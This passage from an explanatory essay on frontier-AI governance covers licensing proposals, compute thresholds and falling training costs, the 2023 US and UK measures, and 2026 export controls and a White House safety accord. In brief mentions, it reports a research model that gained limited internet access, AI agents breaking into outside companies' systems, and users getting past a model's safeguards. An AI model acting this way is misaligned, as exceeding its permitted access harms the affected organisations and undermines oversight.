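3. **Testing the finished model.** The company looks for dangerous capabilities and checks whether the model reliably does what its users and developers intend. Outside experts get enough access, time and money to do their own tests.
4. **Applying to deploy.** The results place the model in one of four risk classes, each with its own conditions.
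5. **Keeping the licence.** The company repeats a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months and before any large update, and reports incidents. It must be able to withdraw the model quickly.
6. **Losing it.** For breaches, the regulator can name the company publicly, fine it or, in the worst cases, revoke the licence.

The four classes are easiest to understand from the paper's examples:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Conditions |
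|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school and some high-school biology questions | None specific to frontier AI |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads large amounts of scientific literature as well as a person, without new insights of its own | Limits on who receives the weights, and close monitoring |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Checks on customers' identity, limits on fine-tuning, banned uses |
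| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that designs a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and orders its manufacture | No release; the developer might delete the model |

Claude Opus 5 would probably belong in the third class. Anthropic released it with safeguards because it might help with chemical and biological weapons.

Most licences in other industries cover the sale or use of a product. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for licensing AI development as well. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff may already be using it inside the company, and some companies may never release a model because they use it to invent other things. They found precedents in experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and in the American register of people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. The September 2026 incident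 at OpenAI, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, strengthens their argument, because a licence that covered only public release would not have applied to it.

A development licence is also the more burdensome of the two, since it lets officials delay research before anyone knows what it will produce. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome.

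### How a compute threshold works

A company needs to know before it starts training whether it must apply for a development licence. Altman prefers a threshold based on what a model can do, but at that stage there is no model to test. Engineers can calculate training compute from the plan, so a company could check in advance whether it would cross a compute threshold.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

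C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, N includes only those.

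The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
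| Falcon 40B (2023) | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one. Neither rule created a licensing requirement. The European rule requires developers to notify the authorities, test the model and report serious incidents, while the American order required companies to give the government information.

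The formula counts only the computing power used in the main training run. It leaves out later training by trial and error, and the computing power a finished model uses when it works on a hard problem for hours. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, as Stanford researchers did with Alpaca, and get some of the large model's abilities with a tiny fraction of the compute. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't reliably show which ones are dangerous.

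### Falling costs

In June 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing could not work because training would soon be too cheap to police. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, uses the example of Falcon, an open-weight model that its developers in Abu Dhabi trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days. At the rental prices they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost at under $1 million because large customers pay less.

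Falcon is a weak example against the proposals that had been made. It was trained with about one four-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as a possible threshold, and OpenAI had explicitly excluded models of this kind from its proposal. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a high threshold was "perhaps" more feasible. They made a better argument about what happens to such a threshold over time.

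Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper, which means the cost halved about every 15 months. OpenAI researchers reported the same 44-fold fall in the compute needed, which matters here because a compute threshold is set in operations, not dollars. Training efficiency may improve at a different rate for language models. Amodei told the Senate that the effectiveness of algorithms was doubling every year.

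Suppose a dangerous ability requires exactly 10^26 FLOP when a government sets its threshold there:

| Years later | Compute needed if it halves every 15 months | Compute needed if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 7 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |

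Developers could build this model without a licence almost immediately. If the ability had required ten times the threshold, they would have needed a licence for about another four years at the slower rate. Companies also keep using more compute for their ordinary models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

A regulator can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which risk it wants to control. Raising it makes sense if the worry is the unknown abilities of each new generation, because the rule stays aimed at the few most advanced models. However, the rule then stops covering older abilities, even if they are still dangerous. To control a specific ability, such as help with a biological weapon, the regulator has to lower the threshold. That brings more developers under the rule every year, including the start-ups and academics whom Altman wanted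 to exempt, and the regulator will still eventually fail to control the ability.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". They also thought the delay would have serious drawbacks, because only a few companies would be able to build leading models. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Large companies would also gain influence over what people can say and what they come to believe. These are good reasons to require licenses for only a few models and to set conditions that newcomers can meet.

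### What a regulator could trace

Training at the frontier is hard to hide because it takes so much hardware. The 384 chips used in the Falcon run would need about 68 years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed of that run. Finishing in three months would take about 107,000 of them, and the chips alone would draw more than 40 megawatts. OpenAI suggested tracking both compute and energy use, and Altman told Senator Durbin that few companies made competitive chips.

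Inspectors could also check a company's reported compute against its chip-hours. Each of Falcon's chips could perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the limit for 553,000 chip-hours is 6.2 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^23, or 39% of that limit, which is normal because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a company reported a tenth of what its chip-hours implied, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation.

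Microsoft's plan to license data centres would have given a regulator these records. A dishonest customer could still divide a training run among several providers, so someone would have to combine the providers' reports. Even a customer who split 107,000 chips among ten providers would need more than 10,000 from each.

This advantage does not last. Amodei said chip speeds were doubling every one to two years. If that continues and the compute needed keeps halving every 15 months, the 107,000 chips would fall to about 2,600 to 7,500 after three years, which inspectors could probably still find. After six years, the number would be between 65 and about 520, roughly the size of the Falcon run. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few years.

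Restricting a dangerous ability for four years is worthwhile mainly if society uses the time to become much better protected. Software companies could fix flaws, and firms that make DNA to order could start checking for dangerous sequences, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended.

The larger difficulty since 2023 has been the publication of model weights. China's best open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to ten months, a much shorter lag than falling costs alone would allow. Most come from a few well-funded companies that a regulator could easily identify but no American agency can license. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on independent benchmarks and reportedly beat them on some (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). David Sacks called this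 worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy.

Altman and his co-authors at OpenAI had already argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. They saw this as a reason to build it carefully under inspection. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that even a licensing threshold would require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. The two positions overlap, because an inspectorate that could find every secret training run would give a government most of what it needed to stop one.

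### Whether a regulator could judge a model

Even if the regulator finds every developer, it still has to decide which ones to license, and the tests it would rely on may not be good enough. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that methods for testing frontier models were at an early stage.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that an unreliable test catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse licences to 4 dangerous models and to 9 or 10 safe ones, and would license 1 dangerous model. About 70% of the refusals would be mistakes. A stricter test might catch the remaining dangerous model, but would probably block more safe ones too. That could be justified if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is incorrect homework answers.

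Approving AI models is less like approving medicines than Marcus's comparison suggests. Unlike a drug, a model can change after approval, when its developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools. A drug trial can measure the effect on typical patients, but the danger from a model comes mostly from a few users who are trying to do harm. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that the comparison fit poorly in several places, including the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, and the number of different parties involved in building and using a model. They did not reject approval outright, and thought that experience with other rules and better testing could help overcome some of these problems.

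In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues were more sceptical of all the proposals. Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all require the government to define which systems count and to find people competent to check them. Registration requires much less judgement, because an official can record a model without deciding whether it is safe. Altman's written alternative therefore looks like a better first step than the agency he described to Kennedy.

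Anderljung and colleagues thought expertise was crucial to preventing regulatory capture, and wanted the government to invest in its own AI specialists. They also suggested making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. By 2026, the government was judging frontier models without any of the licensing agencies proposed in 2023.

### The release controls of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic alarmed American officials by warning that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order but withdrew it after technology leaders had already assembled for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed a new version on 2 June.

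Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Sen compares these provisions to the components of a licensing regime. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Trump expressly disclaimed any intention to create a compulsory regime.

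The order has no compute threshold. Security agencies use a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones it covers, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. This is close to the capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023, and it is unaffected when training becomes cheaper. But because the test is secret, a company cannot use it to check whether its model is covered, as it could by calculating training compute in advance under a compute threshold.

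On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary system began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with its cybersecurity abilities blocked. Lutnick relied on export control law and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

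Anthropic believed that officials had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the export controls disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point is serious. Users keep finding ways around every model's safeguards, so a regulator that refuses a license whenever this happens will not license any models.

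Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic's users had regained access by July, after weeks of negotiation. According to Reporter.gr, a White House official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when to release their models.

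Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, disagreed, calling the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). His conclusion suits OpenAI, which was objecting to the same arrangement, but the events of June support it. OpenAI received a request, not an order, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down its main rival's best models. The lawyers writing for Mondaq likewise described the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

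These events show that some enforcement is possible. The government stopped the use of two frontier models within hours, without a new agency or law, because one American company ran them on computers it controlled. The events do not show whether officials could find a secret training run, and the same letter would have had no effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

The 2026 controls lacked most features of the licensing system that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. Under that system, a company seeking a licence would know the safety standards in advance, and independent experts would help judge whether it met them. Anthropic received a letter with no explanation. It was also in court with the government at the time, over its refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Reports of the letter contain no evidence that this dispute influenced Lutnick,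 but a company in that position has good reason to wonder whether it did. A statute with published criteria would make such suspicions easier to test, but it would also give officials a permanent power over companies they may dislike for other reasons.

### Code, speech and export licences

American courts have ruled on export licences for software before. In the early 1990s, the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, and the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeal panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but it never completed the rehearing because regulators had loosened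 the rules. Courts have since protected code only in narrow circumstances, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) explains.

The precedent is therefore suggestive but unsettled. It seems to offer little help to a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, since the government can regulate many commercial services. It is more relevant to a developer who wants to publish a model's weights, as Bernstein wanted to publish his program. If courts extended the ruling to weights, licensing would be legally weakest against publishing them, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. A government could reply that weights are billions of numbers that express very little to a human reader and mainly make a machine work.

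Ball wanted the government to regulate AI laboratories instead of individual models. SmarterX reports that government-certified independent auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework. Officials would not have to approve every release, and the auditors could examine how a company handles a model long before the public sees it. But each company would write the standard it is judged by, so unless the law also set a minimum, a company could pass every audit by promising very little.

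## What governments did in 2023 without passing laws

In 2023, governments that accepted the case for urgency mostly began with measures that didn't require new laws. A licensing system does require one, and passing it takes a legislature's time and votes. Within months, a president or prime minister can ask companies for promises, use powers granted by existing statutes, hire experts, or sign a declaration with other governments.

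Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had different reasons for starting without legislation. Biden also wanted new laws, and said in July that managing the risks of AI would take "new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to Vinson & Elkins' *Biden Enlists Tech Titans in AI Safety Push*. But the opposing party controlled the House of Representatives, so he could not count on passing a bill. Sunak's party had a majority in the House of Commons, and he could probably have passed a law but chose not to try. The slowness of legislatures therefore explains Biden's choice much better than Sunak's.

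| Measure | How long it took to make | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Under three months from the first meeting with chief executives | Nobody directly |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | About 14 weeks after the White House announced that it was drafting one | The Commerce Department, for the reporting duties |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | About five months after the G7 leaders began the process | Nobody |
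| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | About five months after Sunak announced the summit | Nobody |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | About six months after the government funded the taskforce that became the institute | It tested models only with the companies' consent |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace | Nobody directly |

### The White House commitments

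On 21 July 2023, the White House issued a fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials wrote that the administration had "moved with urgency" and promised further action as innovation accelerated. In May, President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July, Amazon, Inflection and Meta had joined them, and American officials had consulted 20 other governments about the text.

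The seven companies made eight promises:

1. to test their models before release, partly with independent experts;
2. to share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other;
3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff;
4. to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made something;
6. to publish what their models can and cannot do;
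7. to give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". That description fits the first commitment, but it is hard to see how a company could break the eighth.

The July promises also applied only to generative models more powerful than any that companies had already released, which excluded GPT-4. Under that wording, a company that never overtook the industry's leaders would have promised almost nothing. When eight more companies signed in September, including IBM and Nvidia, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

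The companies intended their voluntary commitments to apply until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as "an important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). But the text set no date for the regulations, and the White House created no way to check on the companies in the meantime.

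A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a false statement about safety may count as deception. This works best for precise promises, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a vague one, such as a promise to give something priority.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the companies had done by the end of 2024. Apple had signed that July, bringing the total to 16 companies. The researchers used the White House's own wording to turn the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The seventh promise, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

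They then searched for documents that each company had published about itself. A company earned a point on a question only if these documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Since about half the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the promises were evidently hard to interpret.

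The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed just five months before the cut-off, got only 4 points (13%). The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The results also varied a great deal from one promise to another:

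| Promise, or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the company's models can do | All 16 companies did |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic did |
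| Help citizens to understand AI | No company did |

Companies scored highest on the promises that suited their business. Every AI company wants customers to know what its models can do, and would have published this information without a White House request. The score for marking audio and images is inflated because companies that make neither received all four points, as many as Apple earned in total.

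The result for model weights is the most worrying, since a government cannot recall a stolen model. But a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. The need for secrecy only partly excuses a zero, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points, and their competitors could presumably have disclosed something too.

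The study measures what companies did, not what they did because of their promises. OpenAI had already spent six months testing GPT-4 before it made any promises to the White House, and the first companies to sign may have been those whose practices already matched the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, explaining what they changed because of it. The White House could easily have asked for this in 2023.

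### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. He opened the order by writing that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely, and that AI's rapid progress compelled the United States to lead.

Most of the order gave federal agencies instructions and deadlines, such as 270 days to write guidelines on testing. Section 4.2 went further and imposed duties on private companies. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require developers of the most powerful models to report:

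- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack;
- who held the models' weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

Until the department wrote official testing guidelines, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits or a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and computing power.

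The order's definition of a dangerous model resembled the one Anderljung and colleagues had published in July, and gave some of the same examples. A model met the definition even if the company had added safeguards meant to stop people from using the dangerous ability. In practice, a compute threshold determined who had to report until the department produced a better criterion.

The reporting duty in section 4.2 was binding, but the section did not require a model to pass any test. A company whose model gave serious help with a biological weapon had to tell the government about its test results, but could then release the model anyway.

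A president needs a power granted by Congress to order private companies to hand over information, and Biden used two such powers. For American developers, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the government ensure that industry met the needs of national defence. Under the Act, a person who wilfully refuses to supply information can face up to a year in prison. The maximum fine is $10,000, a small sum for an AI company.

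The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected to basing AI testing and reporting duties on a Cold War law. Much of the order dealt with matters such as discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with national defence. The objection is weaker for the reporting duty, since tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks clearly bear on defence. A court might still have decided that Congress never meant the Act to cover routine reports on software a company was developing for sale. Biden's successor revoked the order before any court settled the matter.

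The second power came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. Biden extended an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, instead of declaring a new one over AI, and sent Congress the report that the law requires. Under that emergency, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rules would require these companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

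Biden used an emergency power without claiming that AI was an emergency. This avoided a difficult argument about how near the danger was, but it also limited what he could do. The emergency he relied on concerned foreign hackers, which was a plausible reason to watch foreign customers but would have been a poor basis for halting an American company's training run.

FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reports that by July 2024 the White House said the agencies had completed every action due within 270 days, though it had not made all the results public. The government had also hired more than 200 people through a recruitment drive for AI specialists.

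Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the statutory note on CustomsMobile. Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it without one. Days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under Biden's order. The companies' voluntary commitments outlasted the binding order because nobody had withdrawn them.

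### Britain decides not to rush

The British government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, a day after the pause letter appeared. It proposed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It created no new regulator and at first gave the principles no legal force. Ministers argued that rigid rules could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. They therefore treated the speed of AI development as a reason not to legislate, although it was being used in the US Senate as an argument for legislation.

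The British government did much more about AI over the following months, but it did not change its position on new laws. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, two months after he published an essay on "God-like AI". Sunak also announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety.

Sunak (2023) explained the policy on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and quoted the whole Statement on AI Risk. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

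Sunak accepted that companies should not be "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what those models could become capable of. Others had made much the same argument for regulation, but Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would first learn to test the models itself, in what he called the world's first AI Safety Institute.

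Sunak gave a second reason when asked about this afterwards, saying that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well (City AM's *Rishi Sunak*). The Institute for Government, a London think tank, contrasted the government's activity abroad on future risks with its light-touch approach at home.

Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford called Sunak's view of what people knew about AI "overly bleak". In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he pointed to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. Sunak had a better case on frontier models than on AI in general, since even the developers could not list the models' abilities. But ignorance is a much stronger reason to avoid detailed technical rules than to avoid a duty to report. Four days after Sunak's speech, Biden ordered companies to disclose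 their test results, although no one had yet worked out how the models functioned.

### Bletchley and the G7 code

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had invited China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

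In the declaration, governments called understanding these risks and how to address them "especially urgent". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding and to meet again, but took on no legal duties. The declaration was still an achievement of a kind, because the United States and China rarely sign the same statement about a technology over which they compete. Sunak had also proposed an expert panel modelled on the one that reviews climate science. This became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

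A smaller group of governments, without China, made a voluntary agreement with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. In his October speech, Sunak boasted that the companies already trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. This was true, but it also meant that the companies could withdraw the access. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) closed the meeting by promising to give people "peace of mind that we will keep them safe".

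The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct on 30 October, the same day as Biden's order. The code set out 11 commitments for AI developers, on matters such as risk management, security and public reporting. Companies did not sign up to it as they had at the White House, and no government could punish a company for ignoring it. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began publishing companies' voluntary reports on how they followed the code.

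### What became of the safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside the Commerce Department. The American and British institutes both survived changes of government, but with new names and narrower aims.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a Labour government. Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Ministers now wanted it to focus on crime and national security and leave out bias and freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, but also had to assess foreign AI systems and protect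 American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

People who worried about present harms lost more than people who worried about weapons. Both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, and in 2026 both assessed how well the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 could hack. David Sanger of the New York Times called the American unit a "bit player" in that year's debates and the British one far larger and more powerful (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026)).

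### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. All of these companies except SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments. Some other company heads attended but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

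The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company should have four layers of protection:

1. internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that, for example, they do not hack other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
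4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it (National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*). Companies also do not have to publish their audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). The 2023 commitments were stronger in that respect because they included public reports. The outside audits and the board committee are improvements, since in 2023 nobody had to check whether a company's own safety system worked.

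A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States judged the text by that committee's standard, which is that agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official complained that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement no one can ever prove false. The final paragraph is firmer, since the signatories write there that each of their companies is committed to the controls and audits. But Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, pointed out in a comment reported by Nautilus (*"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*) that they left key terms such as "alignment" undefined. A company can therefore largely decide for itself what it has promised.

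The accord also has defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step but admitted that it left questions open. David Sacks preferred it to waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. The defenders have a point, because companies know more about their models than regulators do, and detailed technical rules can go out of date quickly. An auditor can adapt to a new model sooner than a legislature can amend a statute. But a law could require audits just as a promise can, and could also require the auditor to be competent and independent.

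The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
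| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have the independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor and what is in its timetable. But the accord sets no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet looked at a model. The wording on the board committee is even softer, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

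Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first promises under Biden led to a binding order within 14 weeks. The report could also lead to one, though Trump has praised the companies' willingness to police themselves and shown little interest in regulating them.

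### Preparation for law or a substitute for it

Defenders of the soft measures of 2023 can argue that these measures built the expertise needed to write a good law, because officials who had never tested a frontier model could not have written sensible safety standards for one. The July promise to test models was a first step toward a binding rule, becoming part of a duty to report test results in October. The British institute has become competent at judging dangerous capabilities, and a future regulator could use its staff and methods from the first day.

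Critics can argue that the same measures made a law seem less necessary, because officials can point to a signed promise, a summit and a new institute when asked what the government is doing. Sunak used the phrase "peace of mind" three times in his October speech, while saying that he would not rush to regulate. Marcus summarised the 2026 accord as an agreement by the companies "not to be regulated".

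The two accounts are compatible, and the strength of the evidence for each varies by place. The critics' case is strongest for Britain. Sunak had the votes for a law but cited the institute as his reason for waiting, and he left office in July 2024 without introducing one. The promises are harder to blame in the United States, where a divided Congress might have passed nothing even if the companies had refused to sign, and Biden kept asking for legislation after they did. The European Union was already well into writing its AI Act, and soft measures evidently did not stop it. France, Germany and Italy joined in the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code, and negotiators still agreed on the binding act in December 2023.

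The expertise argument also depends on someone having the power to act on what the experts find. The British institute can discover that a model is dangerous and tell the developer, but it cannot stop the release. By contrast, the European Central Bank already supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, so in 2026 it could give them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

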